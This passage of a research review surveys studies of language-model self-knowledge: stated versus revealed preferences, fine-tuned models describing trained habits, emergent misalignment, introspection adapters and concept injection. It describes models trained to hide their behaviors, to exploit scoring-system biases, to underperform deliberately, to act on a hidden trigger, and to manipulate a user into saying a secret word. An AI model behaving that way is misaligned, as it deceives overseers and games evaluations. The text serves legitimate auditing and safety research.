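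The researchers tested self-knowledge more directly by subtracting each model's forecast about AI agents from its forecast about itself. If the model knew how it differed from others, this difference should have tracked the gap between its behavior and theirs. Overall it didn't. In one version of the test, the correlation was 0.22 for pushback and −0.14 for exam accuracy. Pushback is where the models most plausibly had a little self-knowledge, though the researchers hadn't predicted this in advance. Even there, some models reliably rated themselves firmest in the subjects where they gave in most.

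### Stated and revealed preferences

Other researchers have found that what a model says about its preferences can predict what it does. They use the distinction from economics between stated and revealed preferences, which *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies to language models. A model's stated preferences are the principles it gives in answer to general questions, and its revealed preferences are the patterns in its choices in concrete situations.

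Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested five models at the UK AI Security Institute. They asked each model which of two entities had the more positive impact on the world, for every pair among 72 entities, and ranked the entities by its answers. In separate conversations, a user who had just won $1,000 in the lottery asked which of two entities to donate it to. Rankings based on this donation advice had correlations between 0.94 and 0.98 with the first rankings. Models also refused more often to give donation advice about entities they ranked low, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83.

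The link was weaker on tasks other than giving advice. In a reading test, the user promised to donate the prize money to a particular entity if the model answered correctly. Two models were more accurate when the money would go to an entity they preferred, but by less than one percentage point. One model showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no relationship. On longer tasks that required tools, Slama and colleagues found no effect, though their test could have missed a small one.

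These findings conflict less with Blandfort and Pawar's than they appear to. Asking which entity does the most good is very close to asking which one should get a donation, so the highest correlations mostly show that a model's opinions are stable between conversations. The refusals are better evidence, because a model's answer to one question predicted a different kind of behavior. But the researchers made that prediction. The models never forecast how often they would refuse, and a model that can report which entity it prefers can't necessarily predict its refusal rate.

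The preferences may not be specific to each model, either. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) required 20 models to perform the tasks they chose, and found that they all had similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks. A forum post, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, also describes mostly similar preferences across models. One model's ranking might therefore predict another model's advice quite well. Blandfort and Pawar object that earlier studies of stated preferences had no baseline that predicted behavior without asking the model, whether those studies found that stated preferences matched behavior or differed from it.

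Even when a model's choices are consistent, its other behavior may not match them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), rankings fitted to seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes predicted 94% of their other choices of the same kind, but the paper reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behavior when the outcomes are used as incentives. However, *Value Leakage* (2026) found that how long models persisted in a task depended on who would receive the resulting donation, so the lack of an effect in Slama and colleagues' longer tasks may not generalize. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that the agreement between stated and revealed preferences also depends on whether the method lets models give neutral answers.

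### Training a model on its own rates

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models to predict how often they would answer "yes" to questions about many kinds of behavior. Each training example showed a few yes-or-no questions about one kind of behavior, asked how many times out of 100 the model would answer "yes" to questions like these, and gave the number measured from the model's own answers.

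The test used 40 kinds of question that were left out of training. The models had to predict how much more often they endorsed a behavior when endorsing it meant saying "yes" than when it meant saying "no". This yes-saying tendency differs considerably between models, so general knowledge about AI assistants is little help in predicting it. The correlation between Llama 3.3 70B's predictions and its actual tendency rose from 0.46 before training to 0.93 afterwards. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, it rose from −0.17 to 0.72.

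But training also changed the tendency that the models were learning to predict, by an average of about 27 percentage points in Llama and 5 in Google's Gemma 4 31B. Since the answers used for training came from the original model, the researchers conclude that a trained model's predictions partly describe its old behavior. They give Llama as their example, but their figures for Qwen2.5-72B support this better. Qwen's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with its old behavior and 0.85 with its new behavior. For Llama, the correlations were 0.74 with the old behavior and 0.93 with the new, which suggests that its predictions had largely changed along with its behavior.

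Another round of training on the new behavior would change it again. The professor had a similar problem when his forecast affected how often he wrote his reviews. The researchers trained for only one round, so they don't know whether the behavior would eventually stop changing if they repeated the process.

The models' new knowledge was also narrow. Training did not consistently improve their predictions of exam accuracy or of giving in to pushback. Llama's descriptions of its demographic bias did improve, by 0.22, but forecasts of that bias from other models' behavior also improved by 0.13, even though nobody had trained those models. Fine-tuning had made Llama behave more like the others, which made it easier to predict. Subtracting the 0.13 leaves an improvement of about 0.09 that might be self-knowledge. For Gemma, the same calculation leaves 0.29.

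Training models to predict single answers didn't teach them to describe their rates of behavior either. Blandfort and Pawar repeated the kind of training Binder and colleagues used, with 30,000 examples. Llama's accuracy at predicting properties of its next answer rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its described and actual rates only went from 0.18 to 0.19. Models from three other families also got better at predicting their next answer and hardly changed at describing their rates. Good results on single prompts are therefore poor evidence that a model knows how it tends to behave.

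The researchers suggest that this is because a model computes a single answer while reading the prompt, so training only has to teach it to report that answer. A rate depends on how the model would respond to many prompts, and the model may not represent it anywhere while reading one of them. The model could then learn a rate only as a separate fact about one kind of situation, which would explain why the gains stayed close to the training material. The researchers haven't tested this explanation. Some of the tests they propose need only a model's answers, but the most direct one would look for the model's rates in its internal activations.

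## Fine-tuned models that report policies they were never told about

The training examples in *Strangers to Themselves* told each model how often it answered "yes", so the model could learn the number like any other fact. In January 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues instead trained models on examples of a behavior without describing it, then asked the models what they tended to do. The models could often describe the behavior. For example, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) notes that a model trained on code with security flaws can state that it writes insecure code.

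A correct answer of this kind is a self-report of a trained policy. The researchers ask for it in a fresh conversation with no examples of the behavior, so the model can't infer the policy from its own earlier choices. If the model answered differently before the training, the new answer must come from the changes training made to its weights.

### Lotteries, code and a word game

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of the original tasks with open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. For one task, they trained a small version of Google's Gemma 2 to take risks, such as choosing a 50% chance of a large reward over a modest guaranteed one. For another, they trained Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model from Alibaba, to write code with vulnerabilities.

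The researchers used a larger Gemma 2 for the third task, a game called Make Me Say. The model talks to a user who doesn't know about the game, and tries to get them to say a secret word. It loses if it says the word itself or if the user works out what the word is. The researchers trained one model with the word "ring" and another with "spring".

After ordinary fine-tuning, these shares of the models' answers described the trained behavior correctly:

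| Task | Sample question | Correct self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| Risky lotteries | "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" | 100% |
| Insecure code | "Do you write secure or insecure code?" | 82% |
| Make Me Say, "ring" | Which of these ten words do you want the user to say? | 72% |
| Make Me Say, "spring" | What is the dictionary definition of the word you want the user to say? | 68% |

The rates can't show which behavior is easiest to report, because the tasks used different models. The questions also reveal different amounts about the answer. Guessing would be right half the time when a model chooses between "risk" and "safety", but only a tenth of the time when it picks from ten words. Asking for a definition, or for the title of a film that contains the word, reveals even less. But another question tells the model that the user said "ring" and asks how the model feels, and a cheerful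 reply might mean very little.

Bozoukov and colleagues don't report how often the models gave the same answers before fine-tuning, so the published rates don't show how much difference the training made. The difference was probably large, since an ordinary programming model is unlikely to call its code insecure 82% of the time.

### What a correct answer could mean

The lottery result isn't introspection by Binder and colleagues' definition, which excludes whatever the training data would reveal. Every choice in the training examples was risky, so an outsider who read them could describe the model as well as it describes itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* holds that the result requires models to use privileged access to their own internals, which is true if the outsider sees only the question.

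The model may have stored a fact about itself. Training on many examples in which the assistant takes gambles may also teach it something equivalent to "the assistant likes risk", which it retrieves when someone asks. Researchers call this kind of learning out-of-context reasoning, because the model draws on training examples that are not in its prompt.

Alternatively, the training may have made the model favor the idea of risk in general. It might then answer "risk" whether asked about its own preferences or those of its users, other AI systems or the average retiree. A generic-subject control would detect this, but Bozoukov and colleagues didn't report one for any of the tasks. They found that adding a single fixed steering vector to a model's activations could produce nearly the same reports, which makes a broad shift more plausible.

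A model might also monitor its decisions, or simulate its response to a typical lottery and report the result. Such a report would change with the behavior, unlike a stored fact.

A stored fact would be good enough for planning as long as it remained true, as the department's records were for Professor Procrastinate. A broad shift would be less useful, because a model that attributes its own habits to everyone can't tell when another system would do a job better.

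### Random preferences

A liking for risk is a broad trait that a single word can express. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained models to have preferences that were much more detailed and that nobody could guess. They gave each of 100 characters one kind of decision to make. Macbeth always chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differed in the same five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. The researchers gave each character five random weights between −100 and 100. If an option has the value $o_i$ on attribute $i$, and the character's weight for that attribute is $\omega_i$, the character chooses the option with the higher total

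$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i\, o_i$$

Suppose condos differ only in size and ceiling height, and Macbeth gives size a weight of 40 and height a weight of −80. A condo that scores 0.3 for size and 0.1 for height totals $12 - 8 = 4$. One that scores 0.8 and 0.9 totals $32 - 72 = -40$, so Macbeth chooses the smaller condo with the lower ceiling.

The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without mentioning the weights. They then had the models make 50 new choices for each character, and calculated the weights that best explained those choices. These learned weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 and 0.87, so the training had mostly worked.

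In separate conversations, the researchers told the models to decide as one of the characters but report only how heavily they were weighting each attribute. They did this ten times for each character and averaged the answers. The correlation between the reported and learned weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o (95% interval 0.47 to 0.62) and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini (0.42 to 0.59).

The original models, which had never seen the characters' choices, answered the same questions, but their reports had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the fine-tuned models' weights. So common sense about condos can't explain the fine-tuned models' accuracy. The fine-tuned models also couldn't have inferred the weights from their choices in the same conversation, because they hadn't made any there.

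A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights. The best human result that Plunkett and colleagues cite is a correlation of about 0.80, for people asked about their own decisions.

### Practice at reporting

Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models to report their weights, using the correct weights for 50 of the characters and testing the models on the other 50. They then swapped the two halves and repeated the process. The correlations rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini.

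The researchers trained the models to report the random weights they had intended to instill, rather than the slightly different weights the models had learned. The differences probably came from common sense, such as a leftover tendency to like large condos. If the researchers had trained the models to report the learned weights, the models might have improved just by adding common sense to their answers.

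The training also made the models' reports more accurate for 100 new characters whose choices they had never seen. When a model decides which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer, it has to rely on its existing ideas about him. The correlation between reported and actual weights for such decisions rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

This shows that the training did more than help the models recall the weights from the first round. But the new characters' weights weren't random, so common sense is again a possible explanation. A model may choose a plain cereal for Jean Valjean because he is poor, and say that price matters to him for the same reason. Another model with the same ideas about him might describe those choices equally well. The new decisions also had the same form as the old ones, with two options and five attributes. The researchers didn't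 test whether the training helps models describe other kinds of decisions.

### Knowledge of oneself or of Macbeth?

Singh and colleagues call this the most carefully controlled positive result on self-reports, but they think the fine-tuning may have stored the weights as facts, which the models retrieved without monitoring any decision. Plunkett and colleagues also say they don't know whether the models introspected. Training a model to choose in a certain way may, as a side effect, train it to describe that way of choosing.

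The training prompts told the model to imagine that it was Macbeth, so the facts it learned may describe the character rather than the model itself. Anyone who read 50 of Macbeth's choices could estimate what he cares about. The results are good evidence that a model can combine many separate examples into numbers it can state, but weaker evidence that it knows these numbers as facts about its own behavior.

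One way to test this would be to train a second copy of the model on the same choices, described in the third person as Macbeth's. If the second copy reported the weights equally well, then the first copy would have gained nothing from making the choices itself.

A planner could still use such knowledge. If GPT-4o had to decide whether to let its "Macbeth" persona pick a condo for a client who likes high ceilings, it would need to account for the persona's tendency to avoid them. It wouldn't matter whether the model represented this tendency as a fact about itself or about a character, as long as it correctly predicted its behavior in that role.

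### When narrow training makes a model harmful

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the behavior that models had to describe. Fine-tuning can also have effects that the training examples don't demonstrate. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers about unrelated subjects.

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether models detect their own misalignment. They fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 programming tasks with insecure solutions. They then tried to reverse the misalignment by training the same models on correct answers or secure code.

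At each stage, they gave the model 320 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, such as a request for a way to forge a diploma. They collected ten replies to each prompt and scored the most harmful one. They also asked the model, in several ways, to rate itself on six scales, including good or evil and honest or dishonest. In one version, the model answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each standing for one of the traits.

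On a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), the original models scored about 0.07 for their replies and 0.04 for their self-ratings. These are the averages after each round of training:

| | Wrong trivia: replies | Wrong trivia: self-rating | Insecure code: replies | Insecure code: self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After harmful training | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After corrective training | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

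The self-ratings rose when the models became more harmful and fell when they became less so. Across the 15 model versions, the rank correlation between harmfulness and self-rating was 0.79. This is evidence that self-reports can follow changes in behavior, which is one requirement for a self-model that supports planning.

But after the corrective training, the trivia models rated their own harmfulness at 0.14, while their replies still scored 0.43. The largest model's replies had improved to 0.18, so those of the two smaller models must have averaged about 0.55. They described themselves as almost harmless when their worst replies were still often harmful. If their self-ratings came from monitoring or simulating their own replies, the ratings should have stayed high.

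The trivia result also has a simpler explanation. A model trained to give wrong answers may give a wrong answer when asked if it is good or evil. The right answer for the original model was "good", so the retrained model answers "evil", then returns to "good" after training on correct answers. This explanation would fit the finding that the trivia models' self-ratings were worst when they had to choose between two words and mildest when they gave a number, since only a two-way choice has an obvious wrong answer.

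Wrong answers can't as easily explain the insecure-code models' self-ratings. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on harmful material may learn to call themselves harmful as part of their new behavior. They still consider self-ratings a useful warning sign to use alongside direct tests.

### When description and behavior come apart

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tried six kinds of harmful training on one model, Qwen2.5-32B. The training data were risky financial advice, bad medical advice, dangerous extreme sports advice, insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice. All six made the model more harmful in general.

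The researchers showed each fine-tuned model two descriptions, one of a responsible AI system and one of a harmful system, and asked which it resembled more. The financial, medical and sports models chose the harmful system 96% to 100% of the time. The code, security and legal models always chose the responsible one. Yet counting only the worst of ten replies to each prompt, the security and legal models gave harmful replies to 97% and 92% of prompts, compared with 87% to 93% for the three models that chose the harmful system. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same split between the six kinds of training, though less sharply.

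In another test, each model saw one of its own replies beside an invented alternative and chose the one it would be more likely to write. One reply in each pair was harmful and the other harmless. The financial model picked its own harmful replies 99% of the time but its own harmless replies no more often than chance. The code model picked its own harmful replies only 14% of the time. The 99% result doesn't show that the financial model recognizes its own writing, because a model that always picked the harmful option would pick all of its own harmful replies. Each model seems to have applied one general description of itself to every pair.

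None of the models was good at predicting how harmful a particular reply would be. Before answering a prompt, they predicted scores that were too high for replies that turned out harmless and too low for replies that turned out harmful. Letting them read the reply first helped only a little. The models that called themselves harmful did no better than the others, so a model could accurately describe its behavior in general without knowing when it would occur.

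### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Both studies tested models trained on insecure code, and their measurements are more similar than their conclusions. The GPT-4.1 models rated themselves 0.36 on average. When Weckauff and colleagues used the same kind of rating, their code, security and legal models scored between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 before the training. In both studies, the ratings moved toward "harmful" but stayed below the midpoint. A researcher who compares them with the original rating would conclude that the model has noticed a change, while one who makes the model choose between two descriptions would conclude that it denies the change.

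How harm was measured also matters, because both studies counted the worst of ten replies. A model that gave harmful replies one time in ten would give at least one in ten attempts on about 65% of prompts, since $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$. Qwen's insecure-code model had the same share. A model with that one-in-ten rate could accurately report that its typical behavior resembles the responsible system's. This doesn't justify the self-descriptions of the security and legal models, which were about as harmful as the financial, medical and sports models by the same measure.

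The subject of the training therefore seems to matter, but nobody has established why. According to an idea called the persona selection model, a language model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, and fine-tuning selects among them. Training a model to give reckless financial advice might select a malicious character who would behave badly and admit to being bad. The model would then describe itself correctly by staying in character, without using any information about its own behavior. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that code, security and legal examples strengthen the traits behind harmful behavior but not those behind self-description.

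A model's self-description can change with little change in its behavior. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on 600 examples in which an assistant claims to be conscious, and then on harmful advice. The model rated itself as more misaligned than it did after training on the harmful advice alone, but its replies were hardly any more harmful.

A model may also be able to report what it was trained to do without reporting the side effects of that training. Bozoukov and colleagues' programming model usually described its code as insecure, while Weckauff and colleagues' insecure-code model always described itself as resembling a responsible AI system. The models differed in more than the question they were asked, so the comparison is only suggestive. But a planner that had information about its bad code and not its bad advice would make correct decisions only about programming.

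### Training models to report what they have learned

Plunkett and colleagues improved models' self-reports by training on them. The gains from Zeng and colleagues' reinforcement learning also carried over, to some extent, to kinds of questions not used in training. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied self-report training to behaviors that a developer might not know about.

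They made hundreds of fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behavior, such as adding mistakes when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single extra adapter to make all of these versions describe their behavior in answer to general questions. If version $i$ gets its behavior from the correction $B_iA_i$ to a weight matrix $W$, the model with the extra adapter computes with

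$$W + B_iA_i + BA$$

The researchers kept $B_iA_i$ fixed and trained only the shared adapter, $B$ and $A$, which was the same for every version. Information about which behavior a model has must therefore come from $B_iA_i$, and the shared adapter has to make the model describe it. In a second stage, the researchers trained the adapter to favor accurate reports over invented ones.

One test of the adapter used 56 models that other researchers had trained not to confess their hidden behaviors. An AI investigator made ten guesses about each model, and these included a correct one 59% of the time when it could use the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. Another test used a model trained to exploit 52 biases in an automated scoring system. The model admitted to exploiting 2 of them without the adapter and 16 with it, but never said that it exploited them to get high scores.

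Without an adapter, Qwen models of three sizes described their trained behavior correctly less than 10% of the time, far below the rates in the lottery and code tasks. One likely reason is that Shenoy and colleagues asked open questions, such as whether the model had any unusual characteristics. A question about "risk or safety" identifies the relevant habit, a hint that a model making plans usually wouldn't get.

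The adapter also produces many false reports, because it tends to make models claim behaviors from its training that they don't have. With the adapter, two models trained to underperform deliberately reported doing so in 33.0% of their answers, and models without that training reported it in 15.8%. An auditor can investigate a false report, but a planner that believed it would prepare for failures that would not happen.

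Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter brings out information the models already contain, but they don't claim this is introspection in Binder and colleagues' sense. For most of the behaviors in the adapter's training, someone could have written the same description after reading the examples used to fine-tune the model with that behavior.

*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) studies the side effects of fine-tuning. For example, a company might train a model on ordinary customer-support conversations and unintentionally make it more willing to help with harmful requests, although nothing in the conversations indicates this change. The researchers tested 213 fine-tuned models that other people had published, along with the model each one came from, on 1,523 safety prompts. For each of 13 categories,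 such as violence, they subtracted the original model's average harmfulness score from the fine-tuned model's. They then trained adapters to make the models describe these differences.

The adapters also worked on fine-tuned models and safety categories that hadn't appeared in their training. The resulting reports are closer to what a planner needs than a description of the training examples, because they describe how the model now behaves. But they describe the model without the adapter, and attaching the adapter changes the model, so a planner would have to switch it on for the question and off again before the model acted.

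## What happens inside a model that reports on itself

Shenoy and colleagues' adapter made models describe behaviors they had learned in other training, but it doesn't show how a change in a model's weights leads to a statement about the model itself. To find out, researchers have to look at what a model computes between reading a question and answering it.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a list of several thousand numbers, called the token's hidden state, which each layer modifies. Layers move information between tokens through attention, which gives each earlier token a weight and adds in information from that token in proportion to its weight. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the latest token into a score for every token that could come next.

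### A push toward risk

Fine-tuning can change a great many weights, but its effect may amount to adding one fixed vector to the hidden state. Ignoring a rescaling step, the score for token $t$ is $u_t \cdot h$, where $h$ is the final hidden state and $u_t$ is a list of weights for that token. Adding a vector $v$ to $h$ changes the gap between the scores for "risk" and "safety" by

$$(u_{\text{risk}} - u_{\text{safety}}) \cdot v$$

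Suppose a model is choosing between "safety" and "risk", and the logit for "safety" is 2 higher. At temperature 1, the model will output "risk" 12% of the time. If $v$ shifts the difference by 3 in favor of "risk", that rises to 73%.

Choosing a lottery is more complicated, because the model outputs "A" or "B" and either letter may stand for the risky option. But a vector added in a middle layer also affects what the later layers compute. If the vector strengthens the model's representation of risk, later layers that compare the options with that representation will favor the riskier lottery. The same vector can then change both the model's choice of lottery and the word it uses to describe itself.

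Wang, Engels and colleagues found good evidence for this account in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025). They trained Google's Gemma 3 12B on examples where the answer was always the risky option, or always the safe one. An adapter in layer 22 alone worked as well as adapters in every layer. They then measured what this adapter added to the model's activations at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the additions, from both texts, lay along the same line.

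They also replaced the adapter with a single vector, which they trained on the same choices and added at the last token before the model's answer. The model then described its attitude to risk at least as well as it did after ordinary fine-tuning, although they had trained the vector only on choices, not descriptions.

Some of these directions can be interpreted from the tokens whose scores they raise. For a model trained to be safe, the ten tokens whose scores the adapter's direction raised most included "cautious", "cautions", "lowering", and Chinese and Russian words for reducing, but also the unrelated word "clarinet". Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already represents risk and caution in a form that many of its later computations use, and that fine-tuning strengthens this representation because doing so is an easy way to fit the examples.

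Bozoukov and colleagues tested how small the change could be in the lottery, code and word-game tasks. They used an adapter of rank 1, which means that $B$ has a single column $b$ and $A$ has a single row $a$. Apart from a constant, such an adapter adds

$$BAx = (a \cdot x)\, b$$

to the output for an input $x$. It can push harder for some inputs than for others, but always along $b$. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it has only 16,384 adjustable numbers. The researchers put one in a single layer and compared it with rank-32 adapters throughout the model. They then replaced the small adapter with a fixed vector, which was either the main direction of the adapter's effect or a new vector trained on the same examples. These are the shares of answers that described the trained behavior correctly:

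| What the researchers added | Risky lotteries | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapters in all layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Rank-1 adapter in one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Main direction of that adapter | 100% | 76% | 64% | 53% |
| Vector trained directly | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

The comparison slightly favors the small adapters, because the researchers report the best layer for each task. Even so, a single direction was enough for nearly all the self-reports about lotteries and code, and for most of those about the secret words.

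### One direction per habit

Bozoukov and colleagues compared vectors for risky lotteries and insecure code, both trained in the same Qwen model, and found that their directions were close to unrelated. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, ranged from −0.27 to 0.19. If fine-tuning taught models a general skill of observing themselves, the vectors for different behaviors should be more alike.

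This evidence is weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues trained five vectors for the same task from different random starting points, and those vectors also had low similarity to one another, so vectors that point in different directions can evidently have the same effect. Bozoukov and colleagues also removed from each lottery vector the part that lay along a code vector, and the self-reports about risk persisted. But removing a part with a cosine of 0.27 shortens a vector by less than 4%, so there was little reason to expect the self-reports to disappear.

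The vectors probably supply a particular idea, such as risk, and the original model already has what it needs to use that idea when describing itself. The best evidence for this comes from using each vector on the other task. The lottery vectors produced correct self-reports about insecure code only 18% to 22% of the time, and the code vectors produced correct self-reports about risk 10% or 11% of the time.

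These models may have self-knowledge even if they have only a bias toward one idea. Any correct self-description must be carried by something inside the model, and a direction in its activations could do that. The description is also not correct by accident, since the same change produced both the habit and the description. The missing generic-subject control still matters, because a model pushed toward risk might say that everyone likes risk.

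The description and the behavior both depend on the vector, but the description doesn't depend on the behavior. Similarly, a falling barometer and a coming storm both depend on air pressure. Like a barometer reading, a self-report of this kind is still a useful guide, as long as the vector affects the description and the behavior in the same way.

Wang and colleagues trained a model to take risks if the prompt contained a trigger and to play safe otherwise. Surprisingly, one constant vector could produce this behavior, and the model chose correctly on nearly all new examples of the same kind. The vector seems to change what the model attends to just before it answers, so that the trigger, if present, pushes it toward risk. Yet the model couldn't report that its behavior depended on a trigger, and it did worse than the original model on questions about this dependence.

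Adapters failed in the same way, so the simplicity of a single vector didn't cause the failure. Betley and colleagues had reported better results on this task, so the failure isn't inevitable. But *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), which builds a method for extracting self-reports on the same kind of low-rank change, also notes that such reports get worse when a behavior depends on a trigger.

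A single constant vector can't explain Plunkett and colleagues' results either, because their models reported different weights for each of 100 characters. The vector would have to depend on the name in the prompt. Wang and colleagues used such vectors in a task where a model learned which real city "City 12345" stood for from its distances to other cities. When they added a trained vector only at the codename, the model could answer other questions about the city. Something similar may happen at the name "Macbeth", but then the reported weights would look even more like facts about Macbeth.

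### Working out the answer early

Self-simulation would connect behavior and report more directly. In Binder and colleagues' example, a model has to give the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount". The question includes this phrase, so the model can do much of the same computation as it would to continue it. The hidden state at some middle layer would represent "Fuji". Later layers, which have also received the request for the second letter, would then convert "Fuji" to "u", and the model would output that letter.

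Models can already complete sentences and know a good deal about spelling, so self-prediction training would only have to connect the two abilities. The hypothesis also explains why a model's predictions would change along with its behavior. If fine-tuning made the model continue the sentence with "Everest", the same later layers would produce "v" without further training.

If a model predicts its own behavior by simulating itself, it should also have trouble predicting long answers. When a model writes normally, each token gets its own pass through all the layers, and the model can use every token it has already written. To predict a later word by self-simulation, it would have to do the work of several passes before writing anything. This fits the steep drop in accuracy after the first word and the failures on stories and film reviews. But later words are harder to predict by any method,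 because an answer can continue in more ways, so the failures aren't strong evidence for self-simulation.

*The Self-Execution Benchmark* describes the limitation more broadly, saying that language models can't run themselves internally and have to estimate what their output would be. This seems right for a whole conversation. But running and estimating differ much less for the next word, because the model could do most of the computation that produces the word in the same pass in which it reads the question.

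Binder and colleagues tested models' access to their own behavior and left the mechanism to later work. Researchers could test the mechanism directly by looking for "Fuji" in a middle layer while the model answers the question about the second letter of its next word, then replacing it with the representation of "Everest". If the answer changed from "u" to "v", the model would have used the word it was about to write. They could also compare the model's answers for words that become identifiable in early layers with its answers for words that appear only near the end, when no layers remain to extract a letter.

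*Me, Myself, and π*, the Introspect-Bench paper, does look inside a model, though for a different task. It investigates why a model's forecast of the choice it would make in a dilemma after deliberating is closer to that choice than its immediate answer is. The paper examines Qwen3-32B with the logit lens, a method that takes the model's final step, which converts a hidden state into scores for possible next tokens, and applies it at an earlier layer. This shows how strongly the model would favor action A over action B if it had to answer at that point. In the paper's example, the forecast and the immediate answer diverge at layer 60.

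At that layer, attention from the last token was more spread out when the model was forecasting than when it was answering immediately. The last token's attention weight on itself was 0.059 for the immediate answer and 0.008 for the forecast. Replacing the immediate answer's attention pattern with the forecast's accounted for 23.9% of the shift between A and B. The researchers call this effect attention diffusion and conjecture that it leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma, as written reasoning would.

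The change in attention was consistent across dilemmas, but that doesn't establish what the change does. Entropy, which measures how widely attention is spread, averaged 0.53 higher for forecasts. If the researchers used natural logarithms, this equals the increase from spreading attention evenly over 70% more tokens, since $e^{0.53} \approx 1.7$. A forecasting prompt includes extra instructions to attend to, so some increase would be unsurprising.

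The 23.9% figure seems to come from a single example, and it leaves more than three quarters of the shift unexplained. Asking a model what a thoughtful person would choose might spread its attention in the same way. The finding fits the suggestion that asking for a forecast just makes a model more careful, and doesn't show that the model computes its own later choice.

The same researchers' experiment with randomly assigned first words doesn't show simulation either. Training on answers alone improved the model's replies to questions about those answers, but a model can report its first word correctly just by producing the word it has learned. The improvement on second words is slightly better evidence, though the model still doesn't have to calculate anything from the word.

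### Detecting an injected thought

A model might also monitor its internal states and report what it detects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internals, discusses the hypothesis that a model's internal states naturally include information about its own computation, such as an intermediate plan, and that the model could learn to put this information into words. To test a report about an internal state, researchers need to know what the state is, so some create the state themselves.

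In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether a model could detect a concept added to its activations, a method called concept injection. To get a vector for "bread", he recorded the model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its activations, added the vector while the model processed the question, and asked whether it detected anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, reported an injection before writing the word, and correctly identified the concept.

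Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Injection didn't make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions where the right answer was no, which suggests that a general bias toward yes doesn't explain the reports. Random vectors had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then the model reported only 9 of 100.

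*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts and two large open models. Both models detected injections more often than they identified the injected concept. At the best layers for each task, Qwen3-235B detected up to 53.9% of injections and identified up to 13.9%, while Llama 3.1 405B detected up to 31.7% and identified up to 12.9%. These figures exclude incoherent answers, which strong injections often cause.

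When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Its wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete, pleasant words with no evident connection to the injected concept. Correct names came later in the answer than wrong ones. Stopping the injection before the model began its answer hardly changed detection, but at later layers the model mentioned the right concept much less often.

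Lederman and Mahowald conclude that a model can detect that something is unusual without knowing what it is. The model then guesses, or the continuing injection makes it produce the right word, as any steering vector might. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people may notice that something has affected them and make up the cause.

Later work supports the distinction. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested models that process images as well as text. One of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, reported 61% of injected concepts and 9% of random vectors, and never reported an injection when there was none. But it named the concept in 3.3% of trials, compared with 8.7% when the researchers steered it without asking about its thoughts.

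### What the model detects

Lederman and Mahowald also ran something close to a generic-subject control. They injected a concept into Qwen and asked it whether another model had received an injection. At many layers, Qwen answered yes as often as it did about itself, so its reports at those layers are no evidence of monitoring. At other layers, it answered yes more often about itself. Even at one of the better layers, it reported feeling as if it had hands in 29% of coherent answers and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

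Singh and colleagues tested whether models detect changes to their internal states or only that something is odd. An experiment with only normal and injected trials can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict the same answers. They therefore added trials without an injection, in which a prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often classified these prompts as injections. When the models could choose between an odd prompt, an injection and neither, Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered "neither".

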